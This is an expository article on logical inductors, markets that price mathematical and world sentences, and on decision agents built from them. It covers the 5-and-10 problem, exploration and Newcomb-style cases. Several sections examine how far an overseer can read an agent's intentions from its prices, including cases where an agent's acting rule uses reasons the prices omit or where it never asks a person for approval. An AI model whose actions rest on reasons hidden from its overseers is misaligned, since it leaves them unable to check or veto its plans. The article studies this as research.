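# Whether an agent's actions can be made to follow from its queryable market prices

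## How a market can hold an agent's beliefs, and what it means to act on them

A prediction market is an exchange for contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Suppose a contract pays one dollar if a new bridge opens by 1 June, and it trades at 70 cents. A site engineer who has just watched a load test fail has good reason to sell, which pushes the price down, perhaps to 45 cents, where other people start buying. Forecasters commonly read such a price as a probability, so they would now give the bridge a 45% chance of opening on time. Anyone can look up that number without knowing anything about bridges.

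Some researchers have proposed storing an artificial agent's beliefs in a market that runs inside the agent. Small programs trade contracts on sentences, and the price of each contract is the agent's probability, or credence, for that sentence. An overseer can look up the price to learn what the agent expects. How much this helps depends on a second component, the acting part, which chooses what the agent does. Using a market doesn't ensure that the acting part follows the prices, and it may rely on calculations that the prices don't reveal.

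### Prices for sentences of mathematics

The most developed market of this kind trades contracts on mathematical statements, such as "the $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$th decimal digit of π is a 7". A long enough calculation would settle this statement, but a reasoner who has to name a price today cannot wait for it. Since there are ten possible digits and no shortcut for guessing, a sensible price is about 10 cents for a contract that pays one dollar if the statement is true.

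Ordinary probability theory does not allow that answer. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, and any statement implies a mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. A perfectly consistent reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 before calculating anything. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley set out to describe good probabilities for a reasoner who has not finished calculating. Their answer takes the form of a market.

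### The parts of a logical inductor

A program that Garrabrant and colleagues call the deductive process settles the market's contracts. Each day it publishes a growing list of established sentences, and it never withdraws one. In their standard example, the list on day $n$ holds every theorem of ordinary arithmetic with a proof of at most $n$ characters. The list grows slowly, and the market is meant to price sentences well long before they appear on it.

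Each day the market gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1. A share in a sentence is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.

Traders buy and sell at those prices. A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy for each day, and a strategy is a formula that takes the prices up to and including that day and returns an order. For example, the formula might compare the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation, then buy the cheaper one and sell the other. The program must be efficient, meaning that it writes down its strategy for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$. The formula must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in price produces only a tiny change in the order.

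A "world" assigns true or false to every sentence. To judge whether a trader is beating the market, one values its holdings in every world that the published list has not yet excluded. The trader exploits the market if the lowest of these valuations never drops below some fixed floor while the highest grows without limit. Suppose the market priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader bought one share a day. If the proof appeared on day 20, the trader would have risked at most ten dollars, and every later day would add 50 cents of certain profit.

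A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose neither of two sentences has a proof, but "at least one of them is true" does. If the two trade at 20 and 30 cents, ten shares of each cost five dollars in total and are worth at least ten dollars once the proof is on the list. Trades like this push the prices towards consistency with one another.

The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A logical inductor is any computable sequence of daily prices that meets this criterion.

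### Finding prices that no trader can beat

It is not obvious that such prices exist, because traders see the day's prices before their orders take effect, so the prices have to withstand orders that depend on them. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor exists by constructing one from three routines.

The first routine limits each trader to a budget. Suppose a trader starts with ten dollars, and its past trades have lost six in some world that hasn't been ruled out. It has four dollars left in that world, so if today's order could lose eight there, the routine halves the order. A trader stops trading once its losses reach the whole budget in at least one such world.

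The second routine pools the traders into one large trader. It goes through a list of every efficient trader, adding trader number $k$ on day $k$. It includes a copy of each trader for every whole-number budget $b$, with weight $2^{-k-b}$. The weights shrink fast enough that the pool can never lose more than two dollars. Every weight is positive, so if any single trader could exploit the market, the pool could too, though more slowly.

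The third routine sets the prices. Given the pool's strategy for the day, it looks for prices at which the pool has nothing to gain. Imagine a rule that raises the price of any sentence the pool would buy and lowers the price of any sentence it would sell, by the number of shares in the order, without leaving the range from 0 to 1:

$$\text{new price} = \max(0, \min(1, \text{old price} + \text{shares ordered at the old price})).$$

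Because the orders vary continuously with the prices, this rule is a continuous map from a closed cube of possible prices to itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, it therefore leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the pool buys only what costs a dollar and sells only what costs nothing, and neither trade can make money in any world.

Suppose one trader orders $10 \times (0.8 - p)$ shares of a sentence priced at $p$, and another orders $10 \times (0.2 - p)$. If the first trader has twice the weight of the second, their combined order is zero at $p = 0.6$, the weighted average of 0.8 and 0.2. This fixed point is the day's price.

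The algorithm cannot compute the fixed point exactly, so it searches for fractions close enough that the pool gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$. Those gains add up to less than one dollar over all time. The pool therefore does not exploit the market, so no efficient trader does either.

The market can find a stable price because traders' orders change continuously with the price. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 or above, no price would be stable. A trader whose orders change continuously must reach a price between buying and selling at which it does neither, and the market can settle there.

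### Guarantees in the limit, and the cost of reaching them

This one condition implies that the price of every sentence converges, and that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. Prices can also become accurate before proofs are found. Suppose a program is slow to run but always outputs 0, 1 or 2. For each $n$, the sentence "on input $n$ the output is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down but very slow to check. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the $n$th sentence on day $n$ approaches one dollar as $n$ grows, however long the individual proofs are.

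A similar theorem applies to a list of sentences of the form "this digit of π is a 7", where the digits' positions increase extremely fast along the list. Suppose no efficient rule, including rules that use the market's prices, can pick out a sub-list in which the frequency of 7s differs from one in ten. Then the price of the $n$th sentence on day $n$ approaches 10 cents. Much later, once the digit can be calculated, the price of that sentence moves to \$0 or \$1.

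All of these statements describe what happens eventually, with no date by which it must happen. One theorem in the paper shows that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if every price on day 23 is set to zero, or if the prices on any finite number of days are corrupted. An overseer who reads one price on one day therefore has no formal assurance about that price.

No program can calculate how long to wait for the price of every provable sentence to get close to one dollar. Suppose a program could give, for each sentence, a day by which its price must be close to one dollar if the sentence has a proof. We could then test any sentence by searching for a proof while also watching for a price that is too low after the deadline. One of these searches would always finish, so together they would decide whether any given sentence is provable, which no program can do.

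The construction is also extremely slow. Garrabrant and colleagues give no running time, since it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions, but they call it "abysmal". The price-setting routine tries candidate price lists one after another and checks each against every combination of true and false for the sentences under consideration. With only 100 sentences there are about $10^{30}$ combinations. Nobody could run this version on a large problem, so it serves as a proof that such prices can exist and as a standard for comparing other designs.

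### Bets that come back if the agent does something else

To choose between actions, an agent needs to know what would follow from each. The usual device is the conditional price, the price of a bet that the market cancels and refunds if the agent does not take the stated action. Two ordinary contracts can together serve as this bet, so the market does not need a new kind of contract.

The sentences in this framework can also concern the physical world. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the basic true-or-false items could be bits in a webcam image, which the deductive process reports as they come in. Suppose an agent has to drive to a meeting. The contract "the agent takes the coastal road" costs 40 cents, and "the agent takes the coastal road and arrives on time" costs 30 cents. Dividing the second price by the first gives a conditional price of 0.75 for arriving on time, given the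 coastal road.

A trader who thinks 0.75 too low buys one share of the joint contract for 30 cents and sells three-quarters of a share of "takes the coastal road", which brings in 30 cents. The two trades cost nothing on balance. The results, in cents, are these:

| What happens | Joint share pays | Owed on the share sold | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal road, on time | 100 | 75 | +25 |
| Coastal road, late | 0 | 75 | −75 |
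| Another road | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A trader would get the same three results by spending 75 cents on a bet that pays one dollar if the agent is on time and returns the stake if the agent drives another way. The last row is the refund, which means that a trader loses nothing by being wrong about a road the agent never takes.

For a logical inductor, these ratios are sensible probabilities in the long run. Dividing by the price of a fixed condition every day gives conditional prices that themselves form a logical inductor, for the original theory with the condition added as an axiom. Early on, however, the ratios can exceed 1. Before the traders have learned that "A and B" can't be more likely than B, the joint contract might cost 12 cents and the condition 1 cent, which gives a conditional probability of 1,200%. The formal definition therefore caps the ratio at 1.

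The last ingredient is a way to get from probabilities of single sentences to the expected value of a quantity. Let $U$ be a score between 0 and 1 for how well the trip goes, which is what decision theorists call a utility. The market cannot price $U$ directly, but it can price sentences such as "$U$ is greater than one half". Garrabrant and colleagues define the expected value, to a precision of $k$ steps, as the average of $k$ prices:

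$$\mathbb{E}_k(U) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} P\!\left(U > \tfrac{i}{k}\right).$$

The same formula gives the expected utility of the coastal road when one uses conditional prices. Let $k$ be 4, and let the joint contracts "coastal road, and $U$ greater than 0, ¼, ½, ¾" cost 40, 32, 20 and 4 cents. Dividing each price by 40 cents, the price of the contract "coastal road", gives conditional prices of 1.00, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.10. Their average, 0.60, is the expected utility.

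A more familiar method would divide the range of $U$ into intervals, weight each by its probability, and add the results. While prices are still inconsistent, this total can exceed the largest value $U$ can take, because the market may assign high prices to several intervals at once. Averaging numbers between 0 and 1 avoids this problem because the result is also between 0 and 1.

### What an overseer would get from the prices

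Queryable prices are attractive because anyone who can write a sentence in the market's language can look up its price, whether or not they designed the agent. The sentence could be "the agent will be late", "the agent will damage the car", or "if the agent goes ahead with this plan, somebody will have switched off its log by Friday". Writing down goals that remain acceptable when a capable system pursues them hard is notoriously difficult, and asking what the system expects to happen looks easier. An overseer who learns that a plan will probably wreck the car can veto it without first settling what the agent ought to want or what makes plans good in general.

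Even an ideal market gives only limited access to an agent's beliefs. On any given day, the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues constructed lists prices for only finitely many sentences, and every other sentence counts as having price zero. A sentence that no trader in that day's pool has traded therefore gets a zero, and its negation may well get one too. An overseer who took that zero for confident disbelief would be badly misled. The overseer also can't direct the market's computation to a question that matters, because the algorithm works through its list of traders in order, whether or not any of them is relevant to the car.

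A price also comes without reasons. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter statement of the same theory, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) admit that the way their inductor updates its beliefs is "not very transparent". Each price is the net effect of many programs, most of which have nothing to do with the question. An overseer can only query further sentences and try to piece together an explanation from their prices.

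### Three senses of following from prices

A logical inductor only prices sentences. An agent also needs a part that takes actions, and the claim that the agent "acts on its prices" can mean several things. This section uses the three names below, which are not established terms, to distinguish claims that are easy to confuse.

- An action is *determined by prices* if it is a fixed, published function of published prices. Anyone holding the function and the price list can work out what the agent will do.
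- An action is *forecast by prices* if the contract "the agent will take this action" already had a high price before the agent took it.
- An action is *fully reflected in prices* if the acting part uses no information about outcomes that the prices lack.

Market prices can predict an agent's actions even if the actions don't depend on the prices. Suppose the part of the agent that chooses actions ignores the market and follows a private schedule, taking the coastal road on odd days and the inland road on even days. Traders that bet on this pattern will make money, and the prices will soon predict each day's road.

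In the reverse case, the agent takes the coastal road exactly when the price of "the agent takes the coastal road today" is below 50 cents. The sentence then undermines itself, because it is true when its price is low and false when its price is high. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's prices for a sequence of such sentences converge to the threshold, here 50 cents, and are so close to it that no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side they will fall on. An observer can therefore compute each day's action from the exact price, even though that price, read as a forecast, gives about even odds.

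For overseers, the more important gap is that prices can determine an agent's action without reflecting all the reasons for it. Suppose the conditional price of arriving on time is 0.75 for the coastal road and 0.65 for the inland road. The agent's published rule is to take the road with the higher conditional price, unless the contract "high tide comes before nine" trades above 0.50, in which case it goes inland. Whoever wrote the rule knew that the coastal road floods at high tide, but no trader has noticed this yet, so the conditional prices don't reflect it. This morning the tide contract trades at 0.90, so the agent goes inland even though the coastal road has the higher conditional price.

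Prices determine the action, and an overseer with the rule and the price list would have predicted it correctly, but the prices don't fully reflect it. The price of "the coastal road will be passable at nine" might be 95 cents, and the overseer couldn't tell from the market why the agent is avoiding the road with the better price, because the fact about flooding is in the rule. A trader could eventually learn that fact and correct the price. The criterion gives some reason to expect this in the long run, but no date by which it will happen.

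The omission is harmless here because the rule is one sentence long and anybody can read it. The published function could instead be a large neural network that takes the whole price list as its input. The overseer could still run the network to find out what the agent was about to do, but anything the network had learned about floods would be as hard to find as if there were no market.

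## An agent that takes the action its prices rate highest

The simplest way to build an agent on a logical inductor is to leave all the evaluation to the market. Each day the agent works out the expected utility of every available action from that day's conditional prices, then takes the action with the highest figure:

$$\text{action on day } n = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n = a).$$

Here $A_n$ is the action the agent takes on day $n$, $U_n$ is the resulting utility, and $\mathbb{E}_n$ is an expectation calculated from the prices on day $n$. If the coastal road has an expected utility of 0.60 and the inland road 0.55, the agent takes the coastal road.

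This agent's prices determine its action by construction. The part that acts has no information of its own about roads or tides and only picks the action with the highest price, so anyone with the price list can make the same comparison. This ties action to price about as closely as an overseer could ask, but the prices can be badly wrong in a way that the market never corrects.

### The 5 and 10 problem

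Suppose an agent may take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and wants only money. It should obviously take the ten. Researchers call this the 5 and 10 problem, and they use it as a minimal test for methods of comparing actions. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, posed it for the agent just described. The utility is a tenth of the amount taken, so $U_n = A_n/10$, which is 0.5 for taking 5 and 1 for taking 10. The agent's source code is

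$$A_n = \begin{cases} 5 & \text{if } \mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n = 5) > \mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n = 10), \\ 10 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The agent faces the same choice every day, so the market has unlimited time to learn. Even so, the agent is not guaranteed to settle on 10 eventually. Garrabrant described a logical inductor under which it keeps taking 5.

The construction resembles the original algorithm, except that one trader starts with most of the money. It spends this money to keep the expected utility of taking 5 near the correct value of 0.5, and the expected utility of taking 10 near 0, although the correct value is 1. The result is still a logical inductor because the logical induction criterion doesn't restrict how much money each trader starts with.

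### Two days of betting

An example with invented amounts shows how the rich trader survives. Suppose it has \$1,000, and a rival that has worked out the true value of taking 10 has \$10. They trade a bundle of contracts that pays $U_n$ dollars, so it pays 50 cents if the agent takes 5 and one dollar if it takes 10. Such a bundle can be made from a tenth of a share in each of the ten sentences "$U_n$ is greater than 0", "greater than 0.1" and so on up to 0.9. Each sale is conditional on the agent taking a particular bill, and the market refunds it if the agent takes the other.

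On the first morning, the list of established sentences contains nothing about that day's payoffs. It therefore doesn't rule out the rival losing its stake, so the rival's budget limits it to \$10. The rich trader charges 2 cents for each bundle conditional on the agent taking 10, and the rival spends its whole \$10 on 500 of them. If the agent took 10, the rich trader would lose 98 cents on each bundle, a total of \$490. It can cover that loss, so the price stays at 2 cents. Meanwhile, a third trader slightly overrates taking 5 and buys 100 bundles conditional on that action from the rich trader at 51 cents each.

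The agent compares 0.51 with 0.02 and takes 5. By the next morning the deductive process has published the action and the payoff, and the bets settle. On the second day the third trader has corrected its estimate, so the price conditional on taking 5 is 50 cents. The rival has its \$10 back and makes the same bet again.

| Day | Condition | Price | Bundles the rich trader sells | Settlement | Its profit |
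|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent takes 5 | 51¢ | 100 | Each pays 50¢ | \$1 |
| 1 | Agent takes 10 | 2¢ | 500 | Refund | \$0 |
| 2 | Agent takes 5 | 50¢ | 0 | None | \$0 |
| 2 | Agent takes 10 | 2¢ | 500 | Refund | \$0 |

After two days the rich trader has \$1,001. The rival, which was right about taking 10, still has \$10. Every later day can go like the second. The rival makes no profit from refunds, so it does not exploit the market, and the absurd price of 2 cents is compatible with the criterion. Garrabrant notes that if settlement takes longer than a day, the same trick works on days spaced further apart.

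If the agent took 10 even once, the price would change a great deal. Suppose the rival stakes all its money $b$ and the rich trader stakes all its money $W$. At a price $p$, the rival can afford $b/p$ bundles and the rich trader can cover $W/(1-p)$. These are equal when $p = b/(b+W)$, so the rich trader cannot hold the price below the rival's share of their combined money. At the start, this limit is about 1 cent. If the agent had taken 10 on day 2, the rich trader would have dropped to \$511 and the rival would have risen to \$500. The limit would then be about 49 cents, and a second loss would ruin the rich trader.

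### Why nothing corrects the low price

This failure is consistent with the theorems about logical inductors. The price of "the agent takes 5" approaches one dollar, as it should, and the price of "the agent takes 10" approaches zero. But the conditional price is a ratio of two shrinking prices. Suppose that on some day "the agent takes 10" costs 0.01 cents, while "the agent takes 10, and $U_n$ is greater than 0.9" costs 0.0002 cents. Taking 10 guarantees a utility of 1, so the two sentences should have the same price. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that differences of this kind vanish in the limit, and this one is already less than a hundredth of a cent. Yet when the agent divides the second price by the first, it gets 0.02 instead of the correct value, 1.

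The problem isn't limited to one stubborn trader. To choose between two actions, the agent needs a price for each, but the market settles only the bets on the action the agent takes. If an action's price is too high, the agent takes that action and the price is tested. For example, if the rich trader held the price conditional on taking 5 at 90 cents, it would have to buy bundles at 90 cents that paid 50 cents, losing money every day. If an action's price is too low, the agent avoids that action, so the price isn't tested.

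*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes the same pattern for other methods of evaluating actions. When a method wrongly rates an action as poor, the agent never takes it, which can remove the feedback that would have corrected the mistake.

The problem can remain even if the agent is never quite certain what it will do. In the survey's example, an agent is confident that it will take the left path, but there is a small chance that a cosmic ray will damage its circuits and send it right. If it does go right, it is probably malfunctioning, so it expects a terrible outcome from going right. This conditional probability is well defined and may be accurate, but it is useless for judging what would happen if a working agent went right, so an agent that always goes left because of it is making a mistake.

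### The same error in agents that search for proofs

The 5 and 10 problem is older than logical inductors. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studied it in agents that choose by proving theorems. (UDT stands for updateless decision theory, a family of decision rules for worlds that may depend on what the agent's algorithm would do.) For each action, such an agent looks for a proof of "if the agent takes this action, the utility is $u$", for some number $u$. It then takes the action with the largest $u$. Here the utility is the number of dollars.

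In formal logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first half is false. If the agent in fact takes 5, then "if the agent takes 10, the utility is 0" is true, as is the same sentence with any other utility. Researchers call such a sentence a spurious counterfactual. It is logically correct but gives no information about the utility the agent would get by taking 10.

An agent can find a spurious counterfactual before it has chosen anything, and take 5 because of it. The argument uses Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system proves "if S is provable, then S is true", it also proves S. Here, S is "the agent takes 5".

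1. Suppose S is provable. Then "the agent does not take 10" is provable too, and so is "if the agent takes 10, the utility is 0".
2. Suppose the agent checks the value 0 first when it evaluates taking 10. It finds the spurious proof and looks no further. For taking 5 it finds the correct value, 5.
3. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes 5, which makes S true.

The formal system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if S is provable, then S is true". By Löb's theorem it therefore proves S, and the agent takes 5.

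The second step depends on the order in which the agent searches. Benson-Tilsen describes a patch by Vladimir Nesov known as "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and takes that action immediately if it finds one. A system that proves only truths can't contain such a proof, so the argument cannot continue past its first step. Benson-Tilsen proves that, in this model, an agent can be sure of the best payoff only if it starts its search for every action with the highest possible utility. This search order works much like Nesov's patch.

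The market agent has something like this patch by accident, because Garrabrant and colleagues set a conditional price to 1 when its condition has a price of exactly zero. If "the agent takes 10" had a price of zero, the agent would give that action the maximum score and take it. The rich trader therefore has to keep the price slightly above zero. Benson-Tilsen foresaw a similar weakness in an earlier theory of probabilities for logical sentences: a rule of taking any action with probability 0 might only make that probability infinitesimal.

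*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, 2012) describes a closer counterpart to the rich trader. In that example, an agent checks a proof supplied by another program and, if it is a valid proof that some action is best, takes that action. A malicious program can supply a proof that is valid but spurious, which the check will not catch. Similarly, the rich trader's prices pass the test of the logical induction criterion because the agent acts on them.

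### Whether stricter logic removes the fault

The market's price for taking 10 is wrong, whereas the sentence that misleads the proof-searching agent is true. This suggests that better logic might fix the market. In a reply under Garrabrant's post, cousin_it pointed out that an agent with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell it whether a proof exists, does not need to play chicken. The problem might then be that the market only approximates perfect reasoning.

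Sam Eisenstat, another commenter, agreed that ideas about provability can solve this instance. The remedy requires prices to obey the rules for "and", "or", "not" and "if" every day, not only in the limit, and every sentence already proved to cost one dollar. The sentence "if the agent takes 10, the utility is 1" has a very short proof, so it costs one dollar. The rules then require "the agent takes 10, and $U_n$ is greater than 0.9" to cost the same as "the agent takes 10". If both cost 0.01 cents, the conditional price is 1, however rich the pessimistic trader is. The agent compares 1 with 0.5 and takes 10.

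Eisenstat nevertheless regarded the 5 and 10 problem as "more of an illustration". The motivating cases are decisions in which the agent lacks the computing power to prove each action's utility and has to generalise from experience. Eisenstat expected these cases to need new ideas.

A variant of the problem shows why consistency is not enough there. Suppose taking 10 yields a utility of 1 if a certain slow program outputs 1, and a utility of 0 otherwise. The program's output does not depend on the agent, and similar programs have output 1 nine times in ten. Traders can learn this frequency without the agent ever taking 10, so "the program outputs 1" rightly costs 90 cents, and the expected utility of taking 10 ought to be 0.9. But suppose "the agent takes 10" costs 1 cent. The laws of probability allow all of that 1% probability to fall within the 10% of cases where the program outputs 0.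 "The agent takes 10, and the program outputs 1" then costs nothing, so the conditional expected utility of taking 10 is 0. The agent therefore still takes 5, even though its prices are all consistent with one another.

Proof-searching agents have a similar limitation. According to *Embedded Agency*, an agent that looks at short proofs first will take the ten dollars in a simple world, where the useful proof is short. If the world behaves the same way but is harder to predict, the useful proof gets longer while the spurious one barely does, so the agent finds the spurious one first.

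A third commenter, William_S, asked whether the basic difficulty is that one trader holds most of the wealth. If so, one could add traders with enough money to keep the probability of every action above some minimum, in the hope that the pessimist would lose its wealth. Eisenstat replied that this would not work, because the pessimist loses money only when the agent actually takes 10, whatever probability the market gives that action. The agent could occasionally take 10 at random, or the designers could use separate contracts for counterfactual questions, but both remedies have their own problems.

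Eisenstat accepted that the rich trader is a worst case. Logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often assume an adversarial trader. Eisenstat expected problems found this way to correspond to real problems in superintelligent agents, but called that a difficult question. Garrabrant's construction proves that the criterion alone does not ensure a sensible choice, but it does not show how often a market would fail if the money started out more evenly divided. In the two-trader calculation above, the pessimist needs more than half the money. Several smaller traders with the same mistaken belief could hold that share between them, and none of them would lose money on the belief as long as the agent takes 5.

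### What an overseer can read from these prices

An overseer can work out which bill the agent will take today from the price list and a one-line rule. The prices also forecast the action, because "the agent takes 5" trades close to one dollar. They fully reflect it too, because the part of the agent that acts adds no information. All three ties between action and price hold, and the agent still gives up five dollars a day.

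Prices conditional on the action the agent is about to take are more useful. If the agent has often taken similar actions, traders who misjudged the results have lost money. An overseer needs this kind of price to veto a plan that will probably wreck the car, although the guarantee behind the price still holds only in the limit.

Prices for the alternatives are much less reliable. Suppose the overseer is considering forbidding the agent to take 5. The market price for the expected utility of taking 10 is 0.02, so the ban appears to eliminate almost all of the agent's income, when it would actually double it. The same could happen with an agent that can stop and ask a person before a risky step. If the price for asking is wrongly low, the agent never asks, and an overseer who checks whether asking is worthwhile sees the same wrong price.

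The overseer can at least look up the price of the condition. If "the agent takes 10" costs a hundredth of a cent, the agent almost never takes 10, and the conditional price has probably had little or no testing. The overseer then has reason to distrust the conditional price, but can't tell from this whether the true value is higher or lower.

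## An agent that sometimes acts at random to test its prices

The pessimistic trader in the 5 and 10 problem keeps its money because the agent never takes the ten-dollar bill. The obvious remedy is to make the agent take it occasionally, even when it looks like the worse choice, so that the bets on it settle. Researchers call this exploration. Garrabrant added it to the agent's source code as two clauses that come before the comparison of expected utilities:

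$$A_n = \begin{cases} 5 & \text{if } P_n(A_n = 5) < \varepsilon, \\ 10 & \text{if } P_n(A_n = 10) < \varepsilon, \\ 5 & \text{if } \mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n = 5) > \mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n = 10), \\ 10 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An agent running this code takes any action whose price has dropped below $\varepsilon$, a small fixed probability such as 0.01.

The code contains no random numbers. If "the agent takes 10" trades below 1 cent, the agent takes 10, and everyone who bought at that price collects a dollar. Traders therefore bid the price back up to 1 cent, where the clause stops applying. The self-undermining sentence about the coastal road works the same way, with a threshold of 50 cents instead of 1. In effect, the agent takes 10 on about one day in a hundred, and the choice of days looks random to every trader. In a 2020 talk, *What would I do*, Garrabrant described the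 general trick as predicting what you would do and then doing the opposite.

### How the tests ruin the pessimist

In the earlier example, the pessimist can still hold the price conditional on taking 10 at about 49 cents after one test. This is just under the 50 cents for taking 5, so the agent goes back to taking 5. The second test, which comes about a hundred days later on average, bankrupts the pessimist. The price then rises to its correct value of one dollar, and the agent switches to taking 10. A richer pessimist would last longer, but the tests never stop, so it would eventually run out of money too.

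After the switch, "the agent takes 5" is the unlikely sentence. Its price falls to 1 cent, and the agent takes 5 on about one day in a hundred, which lowers its average income from \$10 to \$9.95 a day. Garrabrant's formal result is slightly weaker than a guarantee of a steady 1%. The share of days on which the agent has taken 5 keeps returning to about $\varepsilon$ or less, but it can rise in between. The agent might take 5 many times in a row, provided that no efficient trader could predict the run.

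The tests work only if traders cannot predict them. If the agent took 10 every hundredth day on a published schedule, the pessimist could quote an accurate price on those days and 2 cents on all the others, and its bets at 2 cents would never settle.

This requirement weakens the tie between action and price. The exact prices still determine the action, but the action may depend on whether a price is 0.9999 or 1.0001 cents. On a test day, the agent does something the market gave a probability of about 1%. If the designers use a random number generator instead, the prices no longer determine the action, which then depends on a number that the traders must not see.

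A listener at the talk called the exploration clause awful. Garrabrant agreed, but said it seemed to be the best method available for this kind of problem. The agent also has to actually take the bad action with probability $\varepsilon$, rather than just pretend that it might.

### Testing forever, but less and less often

With a fixed $\varepsilon$, the agent wastes 1% of its days forever. Ideally, the tests would become rarer without ever ending. Halving the probability every day shrinks it too fast. If the agent tests with probability $2^{-n}$ on day $n$, the expected number of tests over all time is only one, and a rich enough pessimist can survive that. A probability of $1/n$ also shrinks to zero, but the expected number of tests grows without limit, reaching about 7 in the first thousand days and about 14 in the first million.

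Even $1/n$ is not enough, because the pessimist can bet falsely on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and honestly on the rest. The test probabilities on those days again add up to one. According to a reply under *What would I do*, traders could prevent tests on such days altogether. A second trader buys "the agent takes 10" on each of those days to hold its price just above the threshold. This trader loses its stake each time, but the thresholds are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, so its total loss is bounded. The same scheme works against any shrinking threshold that traders can compute quickly, since they can always pick days that are further apart.

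Garrabrant's remedy, density-zero exploration, gives every efficiently computable infinite set of days its own schedule of tests. Each set $X$ has a positive weight $p(X)$, and the weights add up to 1. On the $k$th day in the set, the agent tests with probability at least $p(X)/k$. The total probability of a test on day $n$ is

$$\sum_{X \text{ containing } n} \frac{p(X)}{k_X(n)},$$

where $k_X(n)$ is the position of day $n$ in the set $X$. Suppose the set of all days has weight ½ and the set 2, 4, 8, … has weight ¼. Day 1,024 is the 1,024th day in the first set, which contributes 0.05%, and the tenth day in the second, which contributes 2.5%. The pessimist's favourite days therefore get far more tests than their neighbours. The overall probability still goes to zero as $n$ grows, because every term does and the weights have a finite sum.

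It is harder to prove that these tests never stop. *A difficulty with density-zero exploration* identifies a gap in the natural argument, which is that if the tests stopped, a trader could earn an unlimited amount by selling "the agent will test today" for about $1/k$ dollars on each day $k$. When news of the tests arrives slowly, the trader accumulates unsettled sales. Any of them might still cost it a dollar, so its possible losses have no limit, and its trading doesn't count as exploitation under the logical induction criterion.

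A cautious seller, who waits for each sale to settle before making the next, may earn only a limited amount. Suppose the price on day $n$ is $1/n$ dollars and the result arrives on day $2^n$. This seller would trade on days 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on, and would earn less than two dollars in total. A later comment fixed this problem by assuming that traders can compute a set of days on which each result arrives before the next sale. The density-zero rule gives that set its own schedule, so a cautious seller could earn an unlimited amount on it if the tests stopped.

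### Newcomb's problem, with the agent's own market as predictor

An agent loses less by acting at random if it tests its prices less often, but every unpredictable test has another weakness when somebody else is predicting the agent. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A clear box holds \$1,000, and an opaque box holds either \$1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put the \$1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has left the box empty otherwise.

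The argument for taking both boxes is that their contents can't change now, so taking both yields \$1,000 more whatever the predictor did. The opposing argument is that agents who take one box usually leave with \$1,000,000, while agents who take both usually leave with \$1,000. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, used boxes of \$1 and \$10 and found that taking one box is the better policy if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. With the traditional \$1,000 and \$1,000,000, the threshold is only 50.05%.

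Garrabrant built a version in which the agent's own market is the predictor:

$$U_n = \frac{A_n + 100 \cdot P_n(A_n = 5)}{1000}.$$

In dollars, before the division by 1,000, the agent receives the bill it takes plus a bonus of 100 times the day's price of "the agent takes 5". Taking 5 corresponds to taking one box. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, the payoffs are as follows:

| What the agent usually does | Price of "takes 5" | Received for taking 5 | Received for taking 10 |
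|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 5 | \$0.99 | \$104 | \$109 |
| Takes 10 | \$0.01 | \$6 | \$11 |

Suppose the agent usually takes 5 at first and receives \$104. On a test day it takes 10. Traders could not foresee the test, so the price of "takes 5" is still 99 cents and the agent receives \$109. After enough tests, the conditional prices correctly show that taking 10 is worth \$5 more, and the agent switches to it. Traders notice the change, the price of "takes 5" falls to 1 cent, and the agent's income drops to \$11. Tests of taking 5 now bring in only \$6, so the agent has no reason to switch back.

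Someone who favours taking both boxes could say the agent has learned correctly, since on any single day the bonus does not depend on which bill it takes. But a designer choosing the agent's code in advance would want it to take 5, because that habit earns over nine times as much. The agent can't learn this from its tests, because each test changes the action without changing the prediction. Garrabrant notes that a much more powerful predictor, able to foresee the tests, would remove the difficulty, since a test of 5 would then earn \$105 and a test of 10 only \$10.

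The prisoner's dilemma produces the same failure between two agents. Suppose each player gets \$3 if both cooperate and \$1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets \$5 and the other player gets nothing. Garrabrant's agent faces an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it by predicting its choice. If the two start out cooperating, the opponent fails to predict a test defection, which earns the agent \$5. The agent learns to defect, and the opponent gradually learns to predict this and defects too. Both end up with \$1, and a test of cooperation now earns the agent nothing.

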